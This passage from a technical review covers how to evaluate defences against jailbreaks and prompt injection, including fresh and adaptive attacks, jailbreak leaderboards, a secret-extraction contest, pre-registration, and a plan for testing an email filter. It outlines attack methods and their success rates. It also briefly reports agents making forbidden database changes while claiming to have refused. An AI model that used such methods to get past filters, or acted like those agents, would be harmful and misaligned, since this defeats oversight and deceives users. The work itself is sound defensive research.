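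Secrecy also gives more power to the organisers, who decide which teams may submit, how often, and what they see. Singh and colleagues could audit Chatbot Arena only because some of its records were public and the site could be scraped. They found the private variants in about 5,800 battles collected from the site. By comparing published leaderboard data, they also found that 205 of 243 public models had stopped, or nearly stopped, receiving votes, while 47 were on the official list of retired models. Arena promised a clearer list in its reply.

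Secrecy is probably worthwhile for a suite that many teams will use over several years, because published attack families stop being useful as unseen threats almost at once. For a single paper, secrecy helps much less and prevents readers from repeating the test. Organisers of a private suite could have a second group inspect it under a confidentiality agreement, run the kind of control that exposed the web-attack collection, and publish how many defences had been tested and how often. Inspectors would be hard to find, since many of the people who know enough about attacks to judge a suite also build defences.

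## Fresh attacks

A secret suite is useful only while it stays secret. The alternative is to test each defence on fresh attacks. An attack is fresh if it was created or first published after the designers froze the defence, and they didn't know about it. The date alone isn't enough, because designers may have seen an unpublished draft or thought of the attack themselves. But it is hard to check what designers knew, so evaluators mostly rely on the date.

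Freezing has to cover everything that affects the defence's decisions, including the alarm threshold and any model the defence runs on. Developers can prove when they froze the defence by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its files. Whether an attack is fresh depends on the defence. An attack published in June is fresh for a filter frozen in May, but it may have been used to train a filter frozen in July.

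### Four kinds of new attack

The date doesn't show how much an attack differs from earlier ones. Researchers use "new" or "unseen" for at least four different things.

| Kind | Example | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instance of a known family | A newly written prompt that uses an old jailbreak technique | The defence did more than memorise published examples | How it copes with other techniques |
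| Known attack adapted to the defence | An established search program run against this particular filter | The defence withstands an attacker who responds to it, with that program and budget | Whether another program or a larger budget would succeed |
| Recombination of known techniques | Two published techniques in one prompt | The defence copes with this mixture as well as with the separate techniques | Whether it copes with a technique nobody has used yet |
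| New mechanism | The first attack through a channel that no earlier attack used | The defence covers something its designers had not prepared for | How it will do against the next new mechanism |

New instances are the easiest to produce and the weakest test. The exploits that Kisielewicz and colleagues collected from the period after Jev's release were new instances, since they all belonged to known classes of web attack. In the example of twenty equally good variants, testing on new instances removed almost none of the selection bias. A defence that fails on new instances still has a serious problem, because it can't handle the techniques it was built for.

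An attack with a new mechanism most closely matches the threat that leave-one-threat-out testing is meant to imitate. But new mechanisms are rare, and each one provides only a single data point. The kinds of fresh attack also overlap. An adaptive attack usually uses a well-known program to produce a prompt nobody has seen before, but the program may sometimes find a new mechanism.

### Attacks from after a cut-off date

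The simplest way to get fresh attacks is to freeze a defence and wait for other people to publish new ones. To avoid waiting, researchers can pick a past date, train on attacks published before it, and test on later ones. They then don't have to judge where one attack family ends and the next begins, and they test on attacks that people went on to invent. However, they already know the later attacks when they design the defence, so those attacks are not fresh in the strict sense, even though the model hasn't seen them.

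The novelty of the later attacks also matters. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) propose in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that new jailbreaks largely recombine skills from earlier ones. They used an automated pipeline to extract skills from 32 attack papers published over two years, then compressed those skills into a small dictionary of basic techniques. They report that combinations of a few earlier skills explain unseen attacks well, and that the explanations improve steadily as the dictionary covers more skills.

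Dabas and colleagues then trained a language model on varied combinations of these skills instead of on individual attacks. They report that this made the model substantially more robust to unseen attacks, including ones spread over several messages, and that it still rarely refused harmless requests. They attribute the gain to covering more skills, not just to having more data.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* uses the same kind of dictionary, and its procedure shows how researchers can measure whether old techniques "explain" a new attack. A language model first describes the strategy behind each known attack in a sentence or two, and a second model turns each description into a list of numbers. If these lists are the columns of a matrix X, the researchers look for a matrix V of basic techniques and a matrix A of weights that minimise

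½ × ‖X − VA‖² + α × (sum of the absolute values in A).

The first term is small when the techniques reproduce the descriptions accurately. The second penalises weights, so most become zero and each attack uses only a few techniques. For a new attack, the researchers find the few techniques that best reproduce its description. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how well those techniques account for the attack, and the researchers rescale the rating to a 0–1 range.

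Such a measure can mislead. A larger dictionary will usually fit a new description better, whether or not the attack recombines old techniques. A language model may also describe a new mechanism in familiar words because it has no others. And an attack can be easy to explain but hard to stop, since a defence that handles two techniques separately may fail when an attacker combines them.

The prompt-injection study includes a small test of whether coverage matters. The researchers trained an automated attacker in five phases and trained a new copy of the defence on the attacks from each phase. When they rewarded the attacker for strategies that the dictionary explained badly, the average rating of its attacks fell from 0.777 to 0.659, and the success rate of a withheld attack against the trained defence fell from 50% to 20%. Without that reward, the rating rose from 0.797 to 0.860, and the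 success rate rose from 20% to 25%. These results fit the idea that variety helps, but the two runs ended only five percentage points apart, and the run with the reward had much more room to improve.

If Dabas and colleagues are right, leave-one-threat-out scores are better forecasts than they might seem, because the next attack will share techniques with known attacks, just as a withheld family does. That would be good for defenders on average, but the attacks that the dictionary explains worst could still cause most of the harm.

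### Rebuilding a suite from published attacks

Organisers can generate new attacks themselves instead of waiting. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that starts from 200 plainly harmful requests in HarmBench and runs existing attack programs on four small open models to produce a large pool of candidate prompts. It then picks 500 prompts, mostly by how many of the four models each one jailbroke, and tests other models on them. Every model gets the same prompts, so the scores are comparable, and organisers can rerun the pipeline to produce a new edition or add a newly published attack.

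Zhang and colleagues tested ten models that had not been used to build the suite. They measured the average attack success rate and how often two models could be distinguished, meaning that the 95% intervals around their success rates did not overlap.

| Suite | Average attack success (%) | Pairs of models told apart (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's own requests | 18.4 | 75.6 |
| Random choice from the pool | 53.1 | 86.7 |
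| Prompts that jailbroke the most of the four models | 81.8 | 71.1 |
| Best prompts for each harmful request in turn | 73.3 | 84.4 |

The last three suites came from one pool, but their success rates differ by almost 29 points. The most successful prompts were less useful for distinguishing between models, because they worked on nearly all of them.

In the test most relevant to renewal, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the suite without any of its original 500 prompts. Among ten models, 41 of the 45 pairs ranked in the same order on the old and new editions. Doubling the suite to 1,000 prompts changed the order of only one pair. So organisers can replace every prompt and get much the same ranking.

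This doesn't show that renewal would fix a contaminated suite. Zhang and colleagues had only just built the first edition, so none of the ten models could have been tuned to it. A model trained on the first edition might lose its advantage on the second, or might keep it because the same attack programs produced both. The new prompts would still belong to known families, and designers can prepare for the programs that generate them. Adding a new attack program would make a stronger edition, and Zhang and colleagues found that the suite became more effective on other models as they added programs.

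### Old mechanisms in new constructions

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) recombined known techniques on a larger scale in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They work with FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests the safeguards of commercial language models. In July 2026 they published a leaderboard and a "Minimal Standard", a list of accessible attacks that any leading model should resist.

The toolkit from Timm and colleagues has 67 components. Twenty-three carry the harmful request, 21 add something around it, 17 change its form, and six continue the conversation after the model's first answer. Most components use mechanisms from public sources, but they wrote a new version of each because they expect developers to have blocked the exact prompts that circulate widely.

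There are more than 10⁸ valid combinations, far too many to run. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester built another 500 by hand. They tested all 1,500 in three stages of increasing size, and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
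|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are a good result against this list, but no successes in 1,000 random draws is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. If the draws were representative of the whole space, some 300,000 combinations could still work. The automatic judges also missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that people identified in a sample of 600 answers, so the counts for the weaker models are probably too low.

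All the attacks were static. Timm and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly query a model and adjust to its answers, because running them across the whole test would cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can work better against the most robust models and have deferred them to a future version.

Publication will change what the next edition measures. Timm and colleagues sent the tested developers an unredacted report before release so that they could fix the problems, and left details that would help an attacker out of the public version. This is responsible, but it means the developers under test know the components better than most outsiders do. If a model withstands the same 67 components next year, its developer will have met the minimum, which is the purpose of the standard, but the result will be weak evidence about attacks that are not on the list.

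A new random draw from the same components would catch a developer who had blocked only particular combinations, but the organisers would need to add components to catch one who had prepared for the existing ones. They plan to update the leaderboard with each major model release and to revise the standard as attacks and defences change. They could also leave a random subset of the components out of both reports and compare later models on the disclosed and undisclosed components.

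Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 already provide a useful baseline. Both went through the same toolkit about two weeks apart, probably too early for the leaderboard to have influenced the later model. The expert combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was as weak or weaker in the other four areas.

### Contests in which the defenders commit first

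A contest can produce fresh attacks if defenders have to submit their work before attackers start. Brown, Carlini and colleagues proposed one for image classifiers in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018). Each defence would label a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Attackers would see its code and could submit any picture, and the defence would lose if it confidently mislabelled even one that all the human judges found unambiguous. To stop defenders from winning by always abstaining, the rules required correct answers on 80% of an ordinary private test set.

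The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money. The organisers would publish the attacks every week, and any new defence would have to withstand all of them before it could enter. Designers could study the published attacks freely, because a defence would still have to survive new ones after entering.

Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up round with three fixed attacks. They predicted that some teams would tailor defences to those attacks and that many others would overfit to them by accident, and they argued for the open contest on these grounds.

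A contest of this kind accounts for attackers who choose where to strike, because a single successful image counts in full instead of being averaged with other results. But it gives very little information about a defence that loses. A defence may also survive because few people tried to break it, which the prize money was partly meant to prevent.

A capture-the-flag competition followed the same order. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes how teams defended a secret hidden in a language model's instructions, using written instructions and two filters on the model's answers. The organisers checked that each defended model could still answer ordinary questions, and accepted 44 of 72 submissions. Teams could attack the defences only after the defence phase had closed. They could practise on copies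 with random secrets before trying for the real one in a limited number of scored attempts.

The attackers broke all 44 defences at least once, but how weak the defences look depends on how one counts:

| Unit | Total | Successful | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack conversations | 137,063 | 5,461 | 4 |
| Pairs of one attacking team and one defence | 1,186 | 610 | 51 |
| Defences | 44 | 44 | 100 |

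A static suite built from these conversations would give a block rate of about 96%, but a team that kept working on one defence got through about half the time. Some of the blocked attempts were also just practice, or early tries by teams that later succeeded.

Most of these attacks were adapted from known ones. Two of the three winning attack teams started with one approach that worked on many defences, then changed it for the harder ones. Two of the three also built winning defences, and attackers often guessed correctly that other teams' defences would resemble their own. Fewer than 5% of the conversations had a distinct first 20 characters, so many attempts were probably variations on a shared template.

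Afterwards the organisers published every conversation for others to use as a benchmark. Replaying the conversations is a much weaker test than the competition was, because they can't adjust to a new defence and the defence's designers can read them.

### Attacks that respond to the defence

An adaptive attack avoids much of the reuse problem because its attacks change with the defence. On a fixed suite, every defence D faces the same attacks:

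static success rate = average over attacks x in the suite of success(x, D).

In an adaptive test, a search program a produces an attack for each of the attacker's goals g, using D's own responses:

adaptive success rate = average over goals g of success(a(g, D), D).

A designer who memorises every attack the program found against last year's defences gains little, because the program will search for different attacks this year. The designer can still tune a defence to the search program, as Croce and colleagues feared with AutoAttack, but this is less convenient than tuning it to a list of prompts.

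The prompt-injection study used both kinds of test on a small open model acting as an assistant with tools. One of the defences in the table, RETA, comes from the same study. It learns from attacks by an automated attacker and checks each action against the user's request. The static figures cover five kinds of fixed attack, and the adaptive figures cover six search programs.

| Defence | Static, average (%) | Adaptive, average (%) | Static, most successful attack (%) | Adaptive, most successful attack (%) |
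|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 57.5 |
| PromptGuard | 10.3 | 27.9 | 31.2 | 57.5 |
| PIGuard | 3.3 | 33.8 | 5.7 | 50.0 |
| MELON | 3.9 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 30.0 |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 25.0 |
| RETA | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 7.5 |

The adaptive attacks ran only on the 40 more vulnerable cases, so the static and adaptive columns aren't directly comparable, but each defence can be compared with the undefended model in the same column. PIGuard, a filter that screens incoming text, cut the average success rate of static attacks to a tenth of the undefended rate but made no difference against adaptive attacks. On a second model, 2.5% of static attacks succeeded with PIGuard, compared with 13.5% without a defence, and 18.8% of adaptive attacks succeeded, compared with 14.2%.

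With 40 cases, each case is worth 2.5 points, so small differences between defences in the adaptive columns mean little. The 50% for PIGuard has a margin of about 15 points either way. RETA's low figures come from its own designers, and a stronger attacker with a larger budget might succeed more often.

The gap between static and adaptive results can appear even without contamination. The study attributes it to defences that check whether a text looks like known injections, which an attacker can avoid by rewording. Separating this weakness from contamination takes a third measurement, with fresh static attacks that use the same mechanisms as the public suite:

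adaptive − public static = (fresh static − public static) + (adaptive − fresh static).

Suppose a filter lets through 5% of the public attacks, 20% of newly written ones and 50% of adaptive ones. The designers' familiarity with the public attacks can account for at most 15 points of the 45-point gap between public and adaptive attacks, and less if the new attacks are simply harder. The other 30 points come from the attacker's ability to respond to the filter. The prompt-injection study didn't test newly written, non-adaptive attacks, so we can't tell from it how much contamination there was, if any.

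Training a model on an adaptive attacker's output can also leak withheld attacks into the training data. In a pilot, researchers trained a model on attacks generated by a program that learns from its successes. The average success rate on five withheld attack families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but this drop may overstate how well the training generalised. The program had converged mainly on two templates, both among the five withheld families, which it had apparently rediscovered. On another of the five, the success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, and a different search program still succeeded in 40% of cases.

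### What fresh attacks cost

Adaptive tests take far more computation than static ones. In the prompt-injection study, running one fixed attack on all 420 cases takes 420 trials of the defended assistant. The most successful search program may use up to 200 trials per case, or 8,000 for 40 cases and 84,000 for all 420.

The strength of fresh attacks also depends on who or what makes them. When combinations of the same 67 components were chosen at random, 6.3% were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's combinations. A model might therefore look much worse in one year's test only because the organisers had hired a better tester.

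An attack is fresh only until it is published, so organisers get the most out of it by collecting many frozen defences and testing them all at once. This prevents contamination, but luck can still inflate the best score. If twenty equally good defences face six fresh families, the best score will be about nine points too high, as in the earlier example. The organisers would need to test the winner on a second set of fresh families to find out how good it is.

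New families also arrive slowly. If three appear in a year, the inequality used earlier for fixed suites gives the average a margin of error of 78 points either way. Waiting longer would bring more families, but the frozen defence may be out of date by then.

### Linking one edition to the next

When the attacks change every year, a drop from 80% to 72% in the share caught can mean a worse filter or a harder test. Organisers can separate the two by running old filters on the new edition. Suppose three old filters caught 80, 75 and 70% of the attacks in the first edition and catch 68, 65 and 56% in the second. They lose 12 points on average, so the second edition appears to be 12 points harder. A new filter that catches 72% of the second edition would have caught about 84% of the first.

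The estimate is rough because different filters lose different amounts of recall. If each filter's recall varies by 12 points from family to family and each edition has six families, chance alone would shift the change in one filter's recall between editions by about seven points, and the average change across three unrelated filters by about four.

It also matters when the designers froze the old filters. If they had tuned those filters to the first edition, part of the 12-point drop comes from losing that advantage, not from harder attacks. If tuning accounts for five of those points, the new filter's adjusted score should be 79%, not 84%. The organisers should therefore rerun filters that their designers froze before the first edition came out.

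Anchor attacks appear in both editions of a suite, so they can be used to compare the editions' difficulty when an old defence is no longer available to test. Suppose an old filter caught 60% of the anchors and 70% of the other attacks in the first edition, and a new filter catches 66% of the anchors and 68% of the others in the second. The new filter is six points better on the anchors. If it has the same lead on the other attacks, the old filter would catch about 62% of those in the second edition, which makes them about eight points harder than those in the first.

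The anchors have to stay secret between editions, or the new filter may have its six-point lead only because its designers studied them. If scores on public anchors rise from year to year while scores on fresh attacks of similar difficulty do not, designers are probably tuning to the anchors. For an adaptive test, the anchor would be the search program, with the same code, budget and attacking model in each edition.

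Rerunning old defences is simple for open models, whose files anyone can keep. Companies retire commercial models and change them without notice, so organisers who want to compare editions over several years need some open defences in the first edition.

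## Sealed tests and pre-registration

Secret suites and fresh attacks stop designers from preparing for a test, but evaluators can still bias the result afterwards. They can drop a family whose attacks look unrealistic, report the mean instead of the lowest score, or retrain a filter whose poor score looks like bad luck. Any of these decisions may be sensible, but people tend to look for reasons to make them only when a result disappoints them.

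In a sealed test, nobody who develops the defence can see the test set, and the evaluators open it under rules they fixed beforehand. To pre-register a test, the evaluators record the hypotheses, the test and the analysis before anyone opens the test data, in a dated document that nobody can alter later.

### What to fix before opening the test

A plan for testing a defence on withheld families has to settle at least eight things.

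| Decision | What the evaluators write down | What they can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen defence | One trained file and the version of any outside model it uses | Retrain until a run does well |
| Family partition | Which attacks form each family, and which families serve for training, tuning and testing | Move a hard family into training after the test |
| Attack budget | Queries, time, access and permitted size of change | Stop the attacker while the defence still looks good |
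| Metric | The formula, including how to average over families | Pick the kinder average |
| Thresholds | The alarm threshold and the harmless data behind it | Reset the threshold on the test prompts |
| Exclusions | How to treat crashes, duplicates and attacks that fail on an undefended system | Drop awkward cases |
| Number of looks | How often anyone who can change the defence learns a score | Peek, adjust and test again |
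| Failure | The result that counts as failure | Call a weak result promising |

The frozen defence has to be a specific trained file, because copies of one design can differ a lot, as the ten training runs in the web-attack study did. A claim about the training recipe needs newly trained copies. Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, studied what neural networks learn about fluid flow and predicted that adding a certain training term would lower one measurement by at least 0.20. On the sealed data, the networks from the exploratory work showed a reduction of 0.262, which would have met the target. Newly trained networks of the same design showed a reduction of only 0.149, so the prediction failed.

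Pre-registrations can easily leave the metric vague. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured how often AI agents damage a company's database while doing office work. Khurdi's plan predicted that a single test run would miss the damage more than half the time, using a "pooled" rate over all model-task pairs that produced damage. The rate is 57.5% if every pair counts equally, but 49.4% if pairs are weighted by their number of damage events, in which case the prediction fails. Khurdi did not notice the ambiguity until the data came in, and reported both figures. Running the finished scoring code on invented data beforehand would probably have exposed the ambiguity.

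A defence can also pass a test because the attacks would have failed without it. Khurdi wanted to show that no task caused damage on every run, which is true of any model that never causes damage. The claim therefore counted as tested only if the held-out models caused at least eight damaging events, and they caused 42. An attack suite similarly needs a minimum success rate against the undefended system, because stopping attacks that don't work is no evidence that a filter is effective.

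### What hashes, commits and registries prove

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, which Modgil used, produces 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file gives a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same string. A developer who publishes a filter's hash in May and the filter in December can therefore show that the filter has not changed since May.

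Organisers can hash a secret suite too, but others may be able to work out a short input from its hash. If organisers hash the names of six families from a public list of 30, anyone can hash all 593,775 possible selections and find the match. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) suggests publishing the hash of an encrypted archive, which nobody can reproduce by guessing the contents.

A commit is a saved state of a project in the version-control program Git. Each commit includes a hash of the one before it, so changing an old commit changes every later one. The hashes fix the order of the commits, but the dates come from the author's own computer, and the author can rewrite the entire history until somebody else has a copy.

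Public registries, such as the one run by the Open Science Framework, store the plan and stamp it with their own date, which is good evidence that the plan existed on that day. However, an author could have seen the data before registering, or registered several plans and published only the one that worked.

None of these records shows that the test data stayed unopened. Modgil wrote code that opened the sealed set only when the frozen evaluation script was running and the plan was committed and unmodified. This prevents accidental access, but a researcher who wrote the check can also remove it, so outsiders can be sure the data stayed unopened only if somebody else holds it.

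### Sealed rounds with simulated attacks

Only one of the 2026 studies in this section tests attacks. In *HydroJEV*, Mu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied alarms in water-supply networks, which can come from a cyberattack, a physical fault such as a burst pipe, an unusual but harmless operating change, or a faulty sensor. They simulated six-hour records of each kind and asked Jev, the commercial model from the web-attack study, to name the cause. They compared its answers with those of hand-written rules, a classifier trained on 200 labelled records, and several large language models.

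Before each round, they froze the question they put to Jev, the analysis code and the hypotheses, and recorded hashes of the question and the code. They generated the sealed records only after that. They analysed each sealed set once, with a script that does not overwrite existing output, and the set then became development data for later rounds. About half the records in each round come from a family in the table, which contains new kinds of attack, fault and harmless event. The rest are new records of the kinds in the training data.

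| Round | Unseen family | Sealed records | What the team tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 80 | Jev alone |
| 2 | A again | 400 | A larger repeat of round 1 |
| 3 | B | 399 | Extra physical checks in the evidence |
| 4 | C | 400 | Two screens that combine Jev with a second judge |
| 5 and 6 | C again | 400 each | The round-4 screens on two other water networks |

Mu and colleagues could use up a test set every round because a simulator produces new records easily. They had fewer new attack families, so although the records were new each time, family A was unseen only in round 1 and family C only in round 4. The team didn't change the tested design in the repeat rounds, so knowing the family can't have helped them much.

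The fresh test sets in round 4 were worth the effort. Mu and colleagues had used the round-2 data to design a screen that accepted Jev's answer whenever Jev judged the cause harmless and otherwise used the hand-written rules. On F1 score averaged over the four causes, the screen beat the rules alone by 0.047 and Jev alone by 0.049 over the four sets from rounds 2 and 3. On the fresh sets, it scored 0.001 lower than the rules and 0.035 lower than Jev. Jev had mistaken 13 of 50 burst pipes for something harmless, and the screen accepted those answers without checking them against the rules.

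The largest gain over the rules, 0.098, came from a round-3 set that the team had not used to design the screen, so overfitting to the design data can't be the whole explanation. A gain on one new test can disappear on the next.

The other screen accepted a harmless verdict only when the hand-written rules agreed, and sent everything else to a slower language model. In round 4 it met its registered target of scoring no more than 0.03 below the language model alone, and it kept 35 to 38% of the records from going to that model. But 21 of the 76 family-C records it accepted as harmless were attacks. The language model alone suspected an attack or a physical fault in 20 of the 50 attacks in that set, compared with 15 when the screen ran first. Mu and colleagues report this, but the drop barely affects the registered metric, which gives all four causes equal weight. A water company worried about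 missed attacks would have wanted a second target, for the share of attacks caught.

The study also includes a test similar to leave-one-threat-out testing, in which the classifier is retrained without the type of event it has to recognise. The retrained classifier's score fell to about 0.24, and Jev beat it by a margin of 0.36 to 0.42 in all four rounds. On the unseen families, though, the classifier trained on all 200 records averaged 0.69 and Jev averaged 0.51. The design explains part of this difference. Burst pipes were the only physical fault in the training data, so a classifier trained without them could never give "physical fault" as an answer. Sealing the tests did not fix this problem, which recurred in all four rounds.

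Among the smaller errors, three of the 40 sealed records of familiar kinds in round 1 were identical to development records, because the random seeds for redrawn records ran into the range reserved for the next set. The team disclosed this, kept the results and took the seeds for all later sets from a new range. A check for copies would have caught the duplicates, which a hash of the plan could not detect.

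Mu and colleagues' plan for round 5 listed eight tests, but they later excluded the sets for four of them. They still corrected for eight tests, so a result with a p-value of 0.0117 missed its threshold of 0.0083, and they reported that test as failed. With four tests, the threshold would have been 0.0167.

### Rules from studies without attacks

Khurdi's and Modgil's studies contain no attacks, and Cruz and Aji propose a contest for language models in general. These works are useful here for their rules, not as evidence about any defence.

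Khurdi did not run the held-out models in the test software until the final campaign, where they ran last. Khurdi planned to read the results once, after all of them had finished. If Khurdi had to repair the software after a held-out model had run, that model lost its held-out status, and that part of the study had to restart with a fresh model. Cruz and Aji are more lenient, since the organisers of their contest would announce the fault, repair it and rerun every submission. Both rules make sense in their settings. Contest organisers don't build the competing models, while Khurdi designed the tasks, wrote the software and read the results, so any late repair could have favoured an outcome Khurdi hoped for.

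Khurdi and Modgil both lost results they would have liked because they had fixed their failure criteria in advance. Khurdi's favourite finding was that agents make a forbidden change while claiming to have refused, which one development model did in 12 of 16 runs. Khurdi's plan required withdrawing the general claim if the two large held-out models mostly caused damage openly. Only one of the 16 damaging runs by those two models showed the pattern, so Khurdi limited the claim to one family of models.

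Modgil built networks with a control that changes one property of the simulated flow, and required the control to work in at least four of five newly trained networks. It worked in three. Modgil noticed that a different rule for finding the control succeeded in the other two, so all five would have passed if either rule were allowed. Modgil published this as an after-the-fact observation and left the verdict at "partially supported", because allowing either rule gives each network two chances to pass. When a question came up about one of the successful networks, Modgil checked it on exploratory data rather than reopen the sealed data.

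Khurdi did not follow the plan completely. The plan required logging each model's numerical precision and an identifier for every request, but the software recorded neither. It also required a rerun whenever more than 20% of the runs for a model and task crashed, but Khurdi kept two such cases in the confirmatory results. Dropping them would have raised the miss rate from 57.5% to 62.5%, so keeping them weakened the study's own claim. Readers can assess these breaches only because the rules were written down. Khurdi also found only five damaging pairs when the plan required at least eight, and reported the rate as descriptive rather than confirmatory. Adding weaker models would probably have brought the number up to eight, but Khurdi declined because that would have defeated the purpose of the minimum.

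Researchers can also adopt only some of these practices. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, asked whether language models improve their answers by revising them. They stated which results would refute each of their three claims and set the smallest gain that would count, 0.01, in advance. After seeing the first results, they added a rule about which data to admit, and they warn that this weakens every analysis that relies on it. Disclosing a late rule is much better than leaving it unreported, though the rule is still weaker than one in the original plan.

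Cruz and Aji's contest borrows from school Olympiads. Teams submit a frozen model, and the organisers test all of them with the same software on tasks that only a small committee has seen. Even the types of task are secret. The organisers publish the rules, budgets and scoring method beforehand, and the tasks and code afterwards. People who contribute tasks can't enter a model in the same round. In a similar attack contest, the organisers would announce what attackers can access and what they are trying to achieve, but keep the attack mechanisms secret.

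Cruz and Aji proposed the contest before anyone had run it, and they acknowledge its limits. A secret task may still resemble something in a model's training data. A company can change the model behind its public interface during the test, so Cruz and Aji would rank such models separately from those the organisers run themselves. The organisers' software can contain errors. A handful of tasks may also favour some models by luck, which is the main difficulty with attack suites too.

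### Objections

Designers may already know about an attack before they register a test on it. A team that registers a test on artificial fog today, for example, has had years to read about fog. The team can state in its plan how much its designers knew. Mu and colleagues list the data they had seen when they designed each round, and a defence team could do the same for every attack family. Readers could then discount the results on families that the designers knew well. Only testing on attacks from after the freeze, covered in the previous section, removes the problem.

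A sceptic could also object that self-kept records are weak proof. Mu and colleagues, Khurdi and Modgil all published their plans in their own online repositories, which doesn't rule out that an author ran the test first and then wrote a plan to fit. Khurdi's and Modgil's failed predictions make this less likely, since someone writing a plan afterwards would probably not include predictions that undermine a favoured result. However, an author could also include a few failed predictions to make the successful ones look more credible.

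It is better for somebody else to hold the sealed families and run the test only after receiving the frozen defence and a link to the registered plan, so that nobody has to trust the authors' dates. Journals and conferences can help by reviewing the plan before any results exist, which also reduces the pressure to hide failures. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS tried this in workshops in 2020 and 2021. Even a private record of the plan has some value to an honest researcher, who might otherwise choose an analysis to suit the data without any bad intent.

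Pre-registration seems to conflict more seriously with adaptive attacks. An adaptive attacker chooses methods after studying the defence, so evaluators can't list the attacks in advance. If they limit the attacker to the methods in a plan, they test only what they foresaw. A workable compromise is to register the attacker's budget, access and success criterion but leave the method open. For example, the plan might allow 200 queries per goal over five days and define success as the assistant carrying out the hidden instruction. It should also name the attackers, because results depend heavily on their skill, as FAR.AI's comparison of random and expert combinations showed.

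A successful attack hardly needs pre-registration, because anyone can run it again and see that it works. Pre-registration matters more for a claim of resistance, because readers can't see the attempts that the evaluators left out. If an attacker gets through on the 250th query when the plan allowed 200, the evaluators should report that the defence passed the registered test, but also report the break, which will matter more to people who deploy the defence.

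A fixed plan can preserve a mistake, such as Khurdi's ambiguous wording or a metric that hides missed attacks. Evaluators can find many such mistakes by rehearsing the whole procedure on the tuning families and on made-up results in which the defence fails. They can amend the plan until somebody opens the test, as long as they date the change. Modgil amended the first plan seven minutes after committing it, before any evaluation. Evaluators can also add analyses after the test is opened if they label them, as Modgil did by marking every result as confirmatory, exploratory or post hoc.

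### A plan for twelve families

Suppose a company is building a filter that checks emails for hidden instructions before an AI assistant reads them. An outside custodian collects twelve families of such attacks, with 300 attacks in each. The custodian puts rewordings of one technique into the same family, removes copies, and keeps only families that succeed at least 20% of the time against the undefended assistant. The custodian then seals three families chosen at random. The developers receive the other nine and don't learn which techniques the sealed ones use.

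The developers train the filter on seven families and tune it on two. Rotating the tuning families, as in nested selection, would make better use of the nine but take more training. They may try as many versions as they like, since nobody will present the tuning scores as evidence, but they log each version. They set the threshold to flag 1% of a collection of harmless emails, then freeze the filter.

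To pass, the filter must catch at least 75% of the attacks in each sealed family and flag no more than 1.5% of 10,000 new harmless emails. A filter that would catch 70% of a family in the long run has about a 3% chance of reaching 75% on 300 attacks. After the sealed test, outside attackers get 40 goals, 200 queries per goal and five working days. They can see whether the filter flags each email, but they can't see the filter's code. The filter fails if they reach more than four goals.

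| Stage | Who acts | What they log | What the developers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Custodian | Source of each attack, mergers, the random draw, and the hash of the encrypted sealed families | Nine families |
| Development | Developers | Every version tried and its tuning scores | Scores on the two tuning families |
| Freeze | Developers | Hashes of the filter, threshold and scoring code, and the plan in a public registry | Nothing |
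| Sealed test | Custodian | The verdict on every attack and email, and any crashes | Scores on three families, once |
| Adaptive test | Outside attackers | Every query and its result | Which goals the attackers reached, and how |
| Fresh round | Custodian | Publication date of each new attack, and the reason for each exclusion | Scores after six months |

The plan requires the filter to catch 75% of the attacks in each sealed family. If it catches 94%, 86% and 52% in the three families, it fails, even though the mean is 77%.

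The developers may now study the 144 attacks that got through in the weakest family and publish an explanation labelled as exploratory. They may also add all three families to their development data and build a second version. They may not lower the pass mark, drop the weak family as unrealistic, or retrain the filter with another random seed and retest it on the same three families. The first version still goes through the adaptive test and the fresh round because the company registered both, and the results could show whether the weakness is isolated.

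If the custodian finds a fault in the scoring code before telling the developers anything, the custodian repairs it, reruns all three families and logs both sets of scores. If the developers propose the repair after seeing scores, it is safer to follow Khurdi's stricter rule, under which the three families lose their sealed status and the company needs new ones.

An attack family is used up for a team as soon as anyone who will make design decisions learns a score on it or which technique it uses. This includes good scores, because a developer who hears that the filter caught 94% of a family will keep whatever produced that result. Other teams can still use the family until somebody publishes its name, its attacks or a score on it, or a developer who knows it joins another company. A family lasts longer if the custodian returns only a single pass or fail for the whole test. Once a family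 is used up, the team can still train on it and check that new versions have not become worse at old attacks, but its score no longer counts as a result on unseen attacks.

The second version therefore needs three more sealed families. The attacks from the fresh round can't be reused, because they were fresh only for the first version.

Each additional attempt also raises the chance that a weak version passes by luck. Suppose any version the company builds would reach the pass mark on only half of all unseen families. Such a version has a one in eight chance of passing three sealed families. If the company tries three such versions, each on new families, the chance that at least one passes is about 33%. The registry entry for the version that passes should therefore list the earlier attempts.

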